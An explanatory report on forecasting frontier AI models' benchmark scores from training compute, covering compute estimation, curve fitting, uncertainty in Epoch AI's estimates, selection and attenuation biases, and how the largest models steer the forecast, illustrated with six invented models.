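# Forecasting benchmark scores of the largest AI models from training compute: few data points, choice of curve and width of prediction intervals

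## How a benchmark score is forecast from training compute

Compute-based forecasting predicts an AI model's score on a standard test from the amount of computation used to train it. The forecaster collects models for which both figures are known, plots score against training computation, and fits a curve through the points. This compute–score curve gives the expected score at each level of training computation, and the forecaster extends it to a model that nobody has tested yet. Most of the method is elementary statistics. It is harder to apply to frontier models, the most capable ones at their release, because they usually lie at the far end of the curve, where few points constrain it, yet these are the models people mostly want forecasts for.

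### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. When a developer does not publish the total, outsiders can sometimes work it out. A language model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Passing one token forward through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is roughly

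C ≈ 6 × N × D

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checks this rule on Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A fuller count, which allows for the length of the training texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7% more. The other method, based on hardware, multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the fraction of peak speed that the chips reached. The research institute Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of training compute figures, prefers to count operations where it can because the hardware method usually needs an assumption about that last fraction, as its *Estimation* explains. For many of the largest models, developers publish too little for either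 method to work well.

Models differ in training compute by factors of hundreds or thousands, so forecasters plot its logarithm. Each unit on a log10 axis is a factor of ten, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is at 24 and Llama 3.1 405B is at about 25.6. On a linear axis from zero to Llama 3.1 405B, every model below 10^24 FLOP would fall in the first 3% of the width. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which moves the frontier one unit to the right on the log axis roughly every 17 months. The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 26.7 on the log axis.

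When compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If ten times the compute raises the score by 12 points, a gain of another 12 points requires a hundred times the original compute.

### Who wants the forecast

Developers forecast benchmark scores because they must settle a model's size and training data before they pay for the full run. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and use it to choose between designs. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a programming test, from much smaller runs, and Meta forecast scores for Llama 3 (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025, *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*). Such curves could also help safety teams anticipate the scale at which models acquire dangerous capabilities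 (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026, *Hinted Scaling Laws*).

Lawmakers want an indicator of a model's capability that is available before its public release. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* justifies this by describing training compute as one of the relevant approximations of what a model can do, and calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

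The threshold depends on the relation between compute and score, although it does not forecast any particular score. That relation shifts over time because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models and advise against using them to track a fixed level of ability. The number of models above a fixed threshold also keeps growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold.

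### Scores and loss

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so blind guessing earns about 25%. MATH Level 5, the hardest tier of a collection of competition mathematics problems, requires the model to produce the answer itself, so guessing earns almost nothing.

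Developers also track a second quantity, the training loss. A language model in its main training phase learns to predict the next token of a text. The loss is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Scaling laws, in the original sense, are formulas for how this loss falls as training grows. A common form is

loss = E + A / C^α

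where E is the part that no amount of compute removes, because text is never fully predictable, and A and α come from the fit.

Loss falls smoothly with compute, but benchmark scores change less smoothly. Suppose a small model gives the right option on a question a probability of 1% and a larger model gives it 20%, while both give one of the wrong options 50%. The loss on the right answer drops from 4.6 to 1.6, but if the marking rule takes each model's most probable option, both models still score zero. A bit more training may then make the right option the most probable, which raises the score on that question from zero to full credit.

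Averaging over many questions smooths out some of these jumps. Even so, Erben and colleagues describe compute as strongly correlated with loss, weakly correlated with performance averaged over many tasks, and an unreliable guide to any individual task. Some forecasters predict the loss first, then convert it into a score. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) compares a conversion of this kind with a direct fit of accuracy to the length of training. The direct fit has fewer steps that can introduce errors, but its curve has to match whatever shape the scores take.

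### Three curves and how to fit them

Write x for log10 of training compute and S for the score. The linear fit is a straight line:

S = a + b·x

Here b is the number of points gained for each tenfold increase in training compute. The line has no upper or lower limit, so at some compute level it leaves the range from 0 to 100%.

The logit fit avoids this by changing the scale of the scores. With p as the score written as a fraction, the forecaster fits a straight line to the logarithm of the odds:

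ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x

A score of 50% becomes 0, a score of 90% becomes 2.2, and a score of 100% would become infinite. When converted back into percentages, the straight line becomes an S-curve that approaches 0% and 100% but never reaches them.

The four-parameter sigmoid is an S-curve fitted to the scores themselves:

S = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

L is the floor and U the ceiling, the lowest and highest scores the test can yield in practice. The curve is halfway between them at x = m, where it is also steepest, with a slope of k(U − L)/4. Forecasters can fit all four numbers to the data, or fix the floor and ceiling beforehand. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which plots scores against the compute of a later training phase, describes the shape in the usual way, as slow gains at low compute, then rapid gains, then saturation.

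To choose the numbers in any of these formulas, forecasters generally use least squares. The residual of a model is its observed score minus the score on the curve. Least squares picks the curve for which the sum of the squared residuals is smallest. Squaring keeps misses above and below the curve from cancelling out, and it makes a miss of four points count sixteen times as much as a miss of one. For a straight line the answer comes from a short formula. If x̄ and S̄ are the averages,

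b = Σ(x − x̄)(S − S̄) / Σ(x − x̄)²  and  a = S̄ − b·x̄

The logit fit applies the same formula to the transformed scores, so its residuals are in log-odds instead of points. The sigmoid has no such formula, so a computer has to search for the best parameter values.

### Six invented models

The six models below are invented, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each was trained with about three times as much compute as the one before.

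| log10 compute | Score (%) | Linear fit (%) | Residual (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.0 | 30 | 29.4 | +0.6 |
| 23.5 | 38 | 37.7 | +0.3 |
| 24.0 | 44 | 45.9 | −1.9 |
| 24.5 | 55 | 54.1 | +0.9 |
| 25.0 | 62 | 62.3 | −0.3 |
| 25.5 | 71 | 70.6 | +0.4 |

The average compute is 24.25 and the average score is 50%. The top of the slope formula comes to 72 and the bottom to 4.375, so the slope is 72 / 4.375, or 16.5 points per order of magnitude. The task is to forecast a model at 26.5, about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times the compute of the largest model in the table. That is 2.25 units to the right of the average, so the line gives

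50 + 16.46 × 2.25 = 87.0%

The line is within two points of all six models, and its forecast of 87% at 26.5 is plausible. But the same line crosses 100% at about 27.3 and gives 103.5% at 27.5. The true relation has to bend somewhere before it reaches 100%, and the six residuals don't show where. The forecast of 87% could be fine if the bend comes after 26.5, but it might come earlier.

### Beyond the last data point

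Reading the line at 24.7 would be interpolation, since there are models on both sides, while reading it at 26.5 is extrapolation. A close fit is decent evidence for an interpolated score but much weaker evidence for an extrapolated one, because different curves can be almost identical over the range of the data and diverge beyond it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a case from reinforcement learning, a training phase in which a model improves by trial and reward. A straight line and an S-curve in log compute both fit the scores well over the fitted range. Beyond that range, which of the two did better varied by training run and benchmark.

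Forecasters express uncertainty with two kinds of range. A confidence interval is a range for the fitted average curve, which at 26.5 is the average score that many models of that size would reach. A prediction interval is a range for the score of one new model, so it is the one to use when forecasting how the next model will score. It is wider because a single model can score above or below the average, as the six models do around their line. A 90% prediction interval should contain the new score nine times out of ten, and the share of scores that actually fall inside is called the coverage. The standard formulas for both ranges assume that the chosen curve has the right shape, so a forecaster who wrongly chooses a straight line gets an interval around the wrong line.

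A back-test checks a forecasting method against results that already exist. The forecaster leaves out the largest or latest models, fits the curve to the rest, and measures how far the forecasts are from the scores left out. Krajewski and colleagues back-tested a formula for accuracy on their own series of language models. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and forecast the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points.

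Van Adrichem and colleagues tried a much longer jump, from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to one trained with 10^23. The large model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the forecast from a standard curve was 13 points too low. The small models had scored close to zero, so there was hardly any trend to extend. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) estimates that its own forecasts are useful up to about two orders of magnitude beyond the largest fitted model, for the models and the test it examines. The jump from 25.5 to 26.5 in the invented example is modest by that measure. However, all three back-tests had the advantage of using models that shared a training recipe, which a plot of the whole industry lacks.

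### Two real trends

Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, fitted industry-wide trends for Epoch AI, with figures from early 2025. On GPQA Diamond, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP struggled to beat random guessing, and some did worse because they failed to follow the question format. Above 10^24 FLOP, scores rose by about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, they rose by about 17 points per tenfold increase, and the trend was much noisier.

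Epoch AI's underlying table shows how much scores vary among models with similar training compute. Three models in the table used between 7.8 and 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. On MATH Level 5, Meta's Llama 3-70B scored 22%, its successor Llama 3.1-70B scored 39%, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B scored 58%. The trend line would predict a 36-point spread like this for about a hundredfold difference in compute. On GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, scored 42% with about 10^24 FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated twenty times as much.

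The newer model did better in both of these comparisons. Denain sees recent models outperforming older ones with equal compute across the data, because training methods have improved. The trends also leave out many of the best performers of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, because they lack compute estimates.

Llama 3.1 405B scored 51% on GPQA Diamond. Adding 12 points per order of magnitude of additional training compute gives a rough forecast of about 64% for a model with the compute of Grok 4. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, only months after the trend, and scored 87%, according to Epoch AI. Starting from one model is cruder than reading the fitted line, and Grok 4's compute is itself an estimate, but neither is likely to account for the 23-point gap. Better training methods probably account for much of it, and a curve with compute as its only input cannot separate their effect from that of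 scale.

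## The largest models: how many there are and how well they are measured

Grok 4 has an outside estimate of its training compute, but many of the largest models have no public figure. The mid-2025 version of Epoch AI's list of models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train has 33 entries, eight of them without a compute figure. Those eight are included because their quality and their developers' hardware together suggest training at that scale. Three of the eight generate video, so they could not be used for a language benchmark anyway. Another 22 models might be above the threshold, but there is too little evidence to say.

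That leaves 25 models with a figure. To be included in a fit, a model also needs a score on the same test under similar conditions. In the data behind Epoch AI's GPQA Diamond trend from early 2025, five models above 10^25 FLOP have both: Mistral Large, Zhipu AI's GLM-4, NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. They lie between 25.0 and 25.6 on the log10 compute axis. Grok 4, at 26.7, used more than ten times the training compute of the largest of them.

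The mid-2025 list has two models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26. Grok 4 brings the total to three, and a summary from Epoch AI that links to data from July 2026 lists no larger training run.

Forecasters expected far more of these models by now. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 released models by the end of 2028. Nobody outside the companies can check how accurate these projections are, because most developers don't publish their models' training compute.

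In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them much less, and that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the total includes reinforcement learning. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4.x models, explained how a figure four times smaller could fit the other evidence. That correction would move a model 0.6 units to the left on a log10 compute axis. Nesov also pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models could exceed 10^26 FLOP without contradicting McCandlish's statement.

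### What an estimate consists of

Epoch AI grades the figures in its main database with three labels, which it defines as 90% intervals. A "Confident" value should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" value within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" value within a factor of 31, or about 0.5, 1 and 1.5 units either way on a log10 axis. The separate list of 33 very large models uses slightly different grades, with 9 models rated high-precision, 14 low-precision and 10 speculative.

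The training compute estimate for Claude Opus 4 is one of the speculative ones. Its parameter count, data size and hardware use are unpublished, so Epoch AI estimates its compute by comparison with other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier and smaller model, probably took between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and Claude Sonnet 4 may be a scaled-up version of it. Opus 4 is larger still, so it almost certainly took more compute than 3.5 Sonnet, and its scale could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Epoch AI therefore gives a plausible range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP and records a value of 1.5 × 10^26.

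On the log axis, the range runs from 25.7 to 26.3, and the recorded value of 26.2 is near the top. Taken literally, the database's "Speculative" label implies a range from about 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^27, which is far wider than the reasoning supports. The label is better read as a rough grade than as an interval for this model. Even the narrower range extends below 10^26, so one of the three models recorded above that level may actually be below it. McCandlish's remark is about later models, but it makes the lower half of the range look more likely.

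Compute estimates with better grades can also rest on weak inputs. For Mistral Large, Epoch AI took a press report that training cost less than €20 million, divided the cost by a rental price of €1.90 per chip-hour, and assumed that the chips ran at 30% of peak speed. For a May 2024 version of GLM-4, it calculated compute from a published count of ten trillion tokens and a parameter count of 200 billion that it found online without a source. The table lists the result, 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, as "Likely". The list of very large models has the same value for a January version of GLM-4, but with a high-precision grade.

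Two sound methods of estimating training compute can also disagree. For Llama 3-70B, counting operations gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the hardware method gives 9.8 × 10^24. Epoch AI's table lists a value in between, 7.9 × 10^24. The same table lists Hermes 2 Theta, which Nous Research built on top of Llama 3-70B, at 6.3 × 10^24, so it appears to have used less compute than the model it was built on.

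GPT-4's training compute is recorded as 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with its own 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25. All five of the GPQA Diamond models above 10^25 FLOP fall inside that interval, so GPT-4's rank among them is uncertain.

### Compute inferred from scores

Some compute figures are estimated from benchmark scores, which is a problem when they are used to predict benchmark scores. When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI fits an S-curve of score against compute for each benchmark, using other models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the score of the model in question, and takes the median across benchmarks. At least six of the 25 figures on the list rest wholly or partly on this method: those for Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2. The estimate for Claude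 Opus 4 depends on it indirectly, because it starts from the estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated each model's compute from its scores. The average error was a factor of 2.2, or about a third of a unit on the log axis. Some errors were larger, as with DeepSeek-V2, which took 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP but was estimated at 4.6 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V2 scored unusually well for its compute, and the method overestimated that compute because it cannot separate efficiency from scale.

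The six invented models show what happens when a forecaster puts such a figure back into a fit. Suppose a seventh model scores 79% and its developer does not disclose the compute. The line reaches 79% at about 26.0, so the forecaster enters 26.0 as the model's compute. The new point lies exactly on the line, so the slope stays at 16.5 and the forecast at 26.5 stays at 87.0%. But the fit now looks more reliable, because the residual standard deviation, a measure of the typical miss, drops from 1.13 to 1.01 points and the data appear to extend half a unit further up the compute scale. The seventh point adds no information about the relation between compute and score, because its compute value came from the line.

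Epoch AI's documentation tells users to leave compute estimates derived from benchmark scores out of any analysis of benchmarks and compute. Its GPQA Diamond data therefore include scores for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro but leave their compute fields blank. This is partly why only five models remain above 10^25 FLOP. Someone who matches the larger list to scores without checking how each compute figure was estimated will get more data points, but the fit will be partly circular.

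### Which models are missing

Leaving out models with undisclosed compute matters because disclosure is clearly related to performance in the GPQA Diamond data. The best score among the five very large models with known compute is 51%, from Llama 3.1 405B. The later 2024 versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which have no compute figure, each scored 58%. OpenAI's o1, which the trend also leaves out, scored even higher.

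Developers who publish their models' weights, such as Meta and DeepSeek, usually also publish enough information to calculate training compute, while those who only sell access usually don't. The curve is therefore fitted mostly to open models. If the closed developers had better training methods in 2024, as their scores suggest, a forecast from this curve would be too low for their next model. If their lead came from using more compute, the curve might predict their scores well. Without their compute figures, nobody can tell these explanations apart.

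Selection can also bias a curve in the other direction, making it too optimistic about what a new training run will achieve. To find large models from lesser-known developers, Epoch AI searched leaderboards for scores at least as good as the weakest of GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. This search would probably miss a big run that produced a mediocre model, and companies have no obligation to announce a run that went badly. If such runs are missing, the curve is fitted only to the successes at each compute level.

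Training compute is also unknown for some smaller models. Epoch AI counted 70 notable base models from 2023, of which 44 had known training compute. There are fewer models at the frontier, so each missing one is a larger share of the data.

### Training compute after the main training phase

Even an exact figure for training compute would not make clear what it counts. Developers follow pretraining, the main phase of next-token prediction, with later phases such as reinforcement learning, and the boundary between phases depends on how the developer describes them. Epoch AI records total training compute in one column and the compute of fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished base model, in another. The figures also count all operations equally, whatever their numerical precision, although newer chips run low-precision arithmetic much faster.

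This mattered less when the phases after pretraining used little compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that developers moved compute into reasoning training during 2025, after finding that it gave comparable gains for a small fraction of the compute needed for more pretraining. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The same article reports that estimates of Grok 4's training compute ranged from near 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP. Grok 4 is currently the rightmost point on the plot, and this range spans a full unit on the log axis.

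Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026), so it can help show how much the later phases of training contribute. GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index, and Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either model but scored 137, below o3.

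Computation at answering time adds a second complication. Reasoning models such as o1 write out long intermediate work before they answer, and they generally score better when allowed to write more, so one model can have several scores at the same training compute. For this reason, Epoch AI does not infer training compute from the scores of o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. A forecaster who includes these models should at least hold the amount of computation used to answer fixed, and has to guess that amount for a model that doesn't exist yet.

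### What a compute error does to the forecast

Suppose the top model in the six-model example actually used twice as much compute as its recorded figure, so that it belongs at 25.8 instead of 25.5. Its score is still 71%. The average compute rises from 24.25 to 24.3, the slope falls from 16.5 to 15.1 points per order of magnitude, and the forecast at 26.5 becomes

50 + 15.06 × 2.2 = 83.1%

Doubling the top model's recorded compute lowers the forecast from 87.0% to 83.1%, and halving it raises the forecast to 90.8%. An underestimate of half a unit, at the limit of what Epoch AI's best label permits, would lower the forecast to 80.6%. An error of a factor of two would not be obvious from the fit, because with the top model at 25.8 the line still comes within two points of all six scores.

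An error in the target model's own compute also affects the forecast. If the forecaster enters 26.5 and the developer uses twice the compute that figure represents, the original line gives a forecast five points too low. An error that multiplies every compute figure by the same factor, including the target's, doesn't change the forecast, because it shifts every point sideways by the same distance.

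Random errors across all the models have a further effect, which statisticians call attenuation: they flatten the line on average, even if overestimates and underestimates are equally common. The model that appears furthest to the right is often there partly because someone overestimated its compute, and its score is lower than a model of that apparent size would normally get. At the left end the reverse happens. If V is the variance of true log compute across the models and σ² is the variance of the errors, then

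expected slope ≈ true slope × V / (V + σ²)

In the six-model example V is 4.375 / 5, or 0.875. Suppose the compute values in the example are the true ones and a forecaster sees them only with random, normally distributed errors, as large as Epoch AI's labels allow. The approximate results are:

| Label for all six models | σ on the log axis | Expected slope | Forecast at 26.5 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
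| No error | 0 | 16.5 | 87.0 |
| Confident | 0.30 | 14.9 | 83.5 |
| Likely | 0.61 | 11.6 | 76.0 |
| Speculative | 0.91 | 8.4 | 69.0 |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for real data, since many compute figures are more accurate than their labels suggest. Llama 3.1 405B's compute, for example, is known to within several percent. But even in the first labelled row, the loss is 3.5 points. The loss grows when the models are closer together in compute. If the example used only the top three models, V would be 0.25, and errors at the "Confident" level would remove over a quarter of the slope. Restricting a fit to frontier models therefore makes it more vulnerable to this error, even though those models most resemble the target.

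The line flattened by attenuation is still the right one for predicting a new model's score if that model comes from the same range of compute as the old ones and its compute estimate is just as uncertain. Frontier forecasts rarely meet these conditions, since the target lies beyond the data and a developer forecasting its own model knows the compute exactly. The formula also requires that errors in the compute estimates be unrelated to the scores. Estimates inferred from benchmarks don't meet this requirement, because a model that does unusually well gets a higher compute estimate.

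### Noise in the scores

Scores have errors of their own. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. If a model has a probability p of answering a randomly chosen question of this kind correctly, and the test has n questions, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 71% on 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.71 × 0.29 / 198), or 3.2 percentage points. Two models of equal ability could easily score four or five points apart. The six invented models all lie within two points of their line, which is closer than one should expect from a test this short.

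The formula treats the 198 questions as a random draw from a larger pool. But every model gets the same questions, and a forecast usually concerns the score on those questions, so some of this error is common to all the models and cancels. The rest arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Epoch AI records a standard deviation between about 1.5 and 4 points for most models in its GPQA Diamond table.

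Repeating the test reduces random variation but not the differences caused by how evaluators run it. Epoch AI gave all the models nearly the same prompt, which asks them to reason step by step and finish with a letter in a fixed format, but its sampling settings varied. The temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, was 1.0 for GPT-4 and 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. Trouble with the answer format can also push a score below the guessing level, and Mistral 7B scored 14%. Developers' own published scores come from more varied prompts and settings, so combining them with Epoch AI's would add points to the plot but also scatter unrelated to compute.

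### Models from the same family

Least squares treats each model as independent evidence. Models from one developer usually share training data, code and staff, so when one scores above the curve, the others tend to as well. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, 19 come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Two of the three models with public estimates above 10^26 FLOP come from xAI.

Successive versions of one model are even less independent. The GPQA Diamond data include three versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, with scores of 41%, 50% and 49%, and two of Gemini 1.5 Pro, with 45% and 58%. Plotting them all would count one product line several times. For its projections, Epoch AI counts only distinct base training runs, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built from it, count as one model. This is a good rule for counting models, but a forecaster fitting a curve must still decide which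 version's score to use.

A standard formula gives an idea of how much information is lost. If n models come in families of m, and the residuals of two models in the same family have a correlation of ρ, then for estimating an average score they are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Six models in two families of three, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth 6 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or three. The effect on the slope depends on where the families lie. When each family includes small and large models, whatever its members share moves them up or down together and largely cancels out of the slope. If one developer made all the largest models, its particular strengths tilt the line, and the fit attributes them to compute. Forecasters can model family differences explicitly, but to estimate them they need several families with models at the top of the range, and above 10^26 FLOP the public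 data contain two developers.

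## How a few large models steer the forecast

The models at the ends of the compute range largely determine the slope of the fitted line, so one developer's strengths can tilt it. Least squares weights errors of the same size equally, but the forecast depends far more on some scores than on others. A short calculation shows how much it depends on each model's score.

### The forecast as a weighted sum

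A least-squares line always passes through the point of averages, so its forecast at a target compute x* is

forecast = S̄ + b·(x* − x̄)

Both S̄ and b are built from the observed scores. Each score Sj contributes to the average with a factor of 1/n. For the slope, write Sxx for Σ(xj − x̄)², the bottom of the slope formula. The top is Σ(xj − x̄)(Sj − S̄), and since the deviations xj − x̄ add up to zero, S̄ drops out and leaves Σ(xj − x̄)Sj. Each score therefore contributes to the slope with a factor of (xj − x̄)/Sxx. Together these give

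forecast = Σ wj·Sj, where wj = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(xj − x̄)/Sxx

The forecast weight of model j, wj, is how much the forecast changes when that model's score rises by one point. The weights add up to 1, and some can be negative. Carnegie Mellon's *Lecture 20* (2015), notes from a regression course, derives the same sum and points out that all the weights grow in magnitude as the target moves away from the average. The scores don't appear in the formula for wj, so a forecaster can calculate every weight before anyone has tested a model.

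For the six invented models and a target of 26.5, x* − x̄ is 2.25 and Sxx is 4.375. The largest model is 1.25 units above the average, so its weight is

1/6 + 2.25 × 1.25 / 4.375 = 0.81

From the smallest model to the largest, the weights are −0.48, −0.22, 0.04, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.81. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the products gives −14.3 − 8.3 + 1.7 + 16.2 + 34.2 + 57.5 = 87.0%, the same forecast as before.

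If the largest model had scored 64 instead of 71, the forecast would be 5.7 points lower (7 × 0.81). A seven-point difference is not unusual, since the scores of the three real models with nearly identical compute in Epoch AI's data spanned 36 points on MATH Level 5.

The largest model's weight also grows as the forecast extends further out, from 0.67 for a target at 26.0 to 1.10 for one at 27.5. Beyond about 27.2 the weight exceeds 1, so an error in that model's score causes a larger error in the forecast.

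### Leverage and influence

Statisticians have two older measures of how much a data point matters, and neither is the same as the forecast weight. Leverage is the weight of a model's score in the line's value at that model's own compute:

hj = 1/n + (xj − x̄)²/Sxx

It lies between 0 and 1, and for a straight line the leverages add up to 2, the number of fitted coefficients. Influence is the change in the results when the forecaster removes a model and fits the line again. The usual summary of it is Cook's distance,

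Dj = ej² / (2s²) × hj / (1 − hj)²

where ej is the model's residual and s is the residual standard deviation, 1.13 points in the example. Cook's distance measures how far the fitted values at all the existing models move when model j is left out.

| log10 compute | Forecast weight at 26.5 | Leverage | Cook's distance | Forecast without this model (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 23.0 | −0.48 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 87.6 |
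| 23.5 | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 87.1 |
| 24.0 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 87.1 |
| 24.5 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 86.7 |
| 25.0 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 87.3 |
| 25.5 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 86.3 |

A point with high leverage doesn't always have much influence on the fitted line. *Influential Points*, a lesson from a Penn State online statistics course, adds one point far to the right of 20 others. If the added point follows the trend, the slope barely changes, from 5.12 to 4.93, but if it misses the trend, the slope drops to 3.32.

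Cook's distance is a poor guide to the forecast in the six-model example. It is highest for the model at 24.0, which is farthest from the line, but that model has a forecast weight of only 0.04, and removing it changes the forecast by a tenth of a point. Cook's distance measures how much removing a model shifts the line at the compute levels of the existing models, while the forecast is for a level where there are none. The usual warning rule for leverage doesn't help either. Penn State's version flags models with more than three times the average leverage. With six models and two coefficients, that threshold is exactly 1, and leverage can't exceed 1, so the rule can't flag any model in a data set this small.

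No single removal moves the forecast by more than 0.7 points (last column of the table), because the largest model scored close to what the other five imply. A line through those five predicts 70.1% at 25.5, and the model scored 71%. If it had scored 64%, the forecast at 26.5 would fall from about 87% to 81.4%, while the forecast without it would stay at 86.3%. The forecast weight measures this sensitivity to the model's score, which a leave-one-out refit misses because it uses only the score the model got.

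The residual of a model with high leverage also understates how far the model is from the trend in the others, because the model pulls the fitted line towards itself. If the largest model scored 64, it would be 6.1 points below the line fitted to the other five, but only 2.9 points below the line fitted to all six. In general, the residual equals the leave-one-out miss multiplied by 1 − hj, where hj is the model's leverage. Robust regression reduces the effect of points with large residuals, so it helps little when leverage keeps the residual small. Carnegie Mellon lists excessive leverage among the problems that robust regression does not solve.

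Leaving out one model at a time can also miss an error that two large models share. Suppose one developer made the top two models, and both score four points higher than in the original example because of that developer's training data. The forecast becomes 92.5%, and removing either model leaves it between 91% and 92% because the other keeps the fitted line high. Removing both brings it back to 86.3%. With real data, it makes sense to leave out all of a developer's models at once, if enough models remain to fit a line.

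### The smallest models

The two smallest models in the example have a combined weight of −0.70, which is close in size to the largest model's weight. Their weights are negative because a higher score at the low end makes the line flatter, so anything that lowers the scores of small models raises the forecast for large ones. Mistral 7B scored 11 points below the guessing level on GPQA Diamond, perhaps because of the answer format. If the smallest model in the example lost 11 points that way, the forecast for the frontier would rise by 5.2 points.

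Scores at the guessing level cause the opposite error. Suppose the test has four options per question and the data include two more models, at 22.0 and 22.5, which both score 25%. The original line would put them at 13% and 21%. Fitting a line to all eight models lowers the slope from 16.5 to 14.0 points per order of magnitude and the forecast from 87.0% to about 82%, even though the two extra models can only guess and their scores contain almost no information about how fast capable models improve.

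There are good reasons to drop models that fail on format or can only guess. Notes from Carnegie Mellon rank the reasons for deleting data. The best is that a value is wrong, which is true of a format failure. The next best is that the value belongs to a different population from the one under study, which is arguably true of a model that can only guess. The weakest is that a favoured curve would fit better without a few points. In that case the notes recommend considering a different curve, and a curve with a floor could include the guessing models without letting them flatten its upper part.

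Dropping small models makes the forecast more sensitive to the largest model's score. In the example, the largest model has a weight of 1.0 without the smallest model and 1.3 without the smallest two. With those two dropped, a score of 64 instead of 71 for the largest model would lower the forecast by 9.1 points, compared with 5.7 when all models are included.

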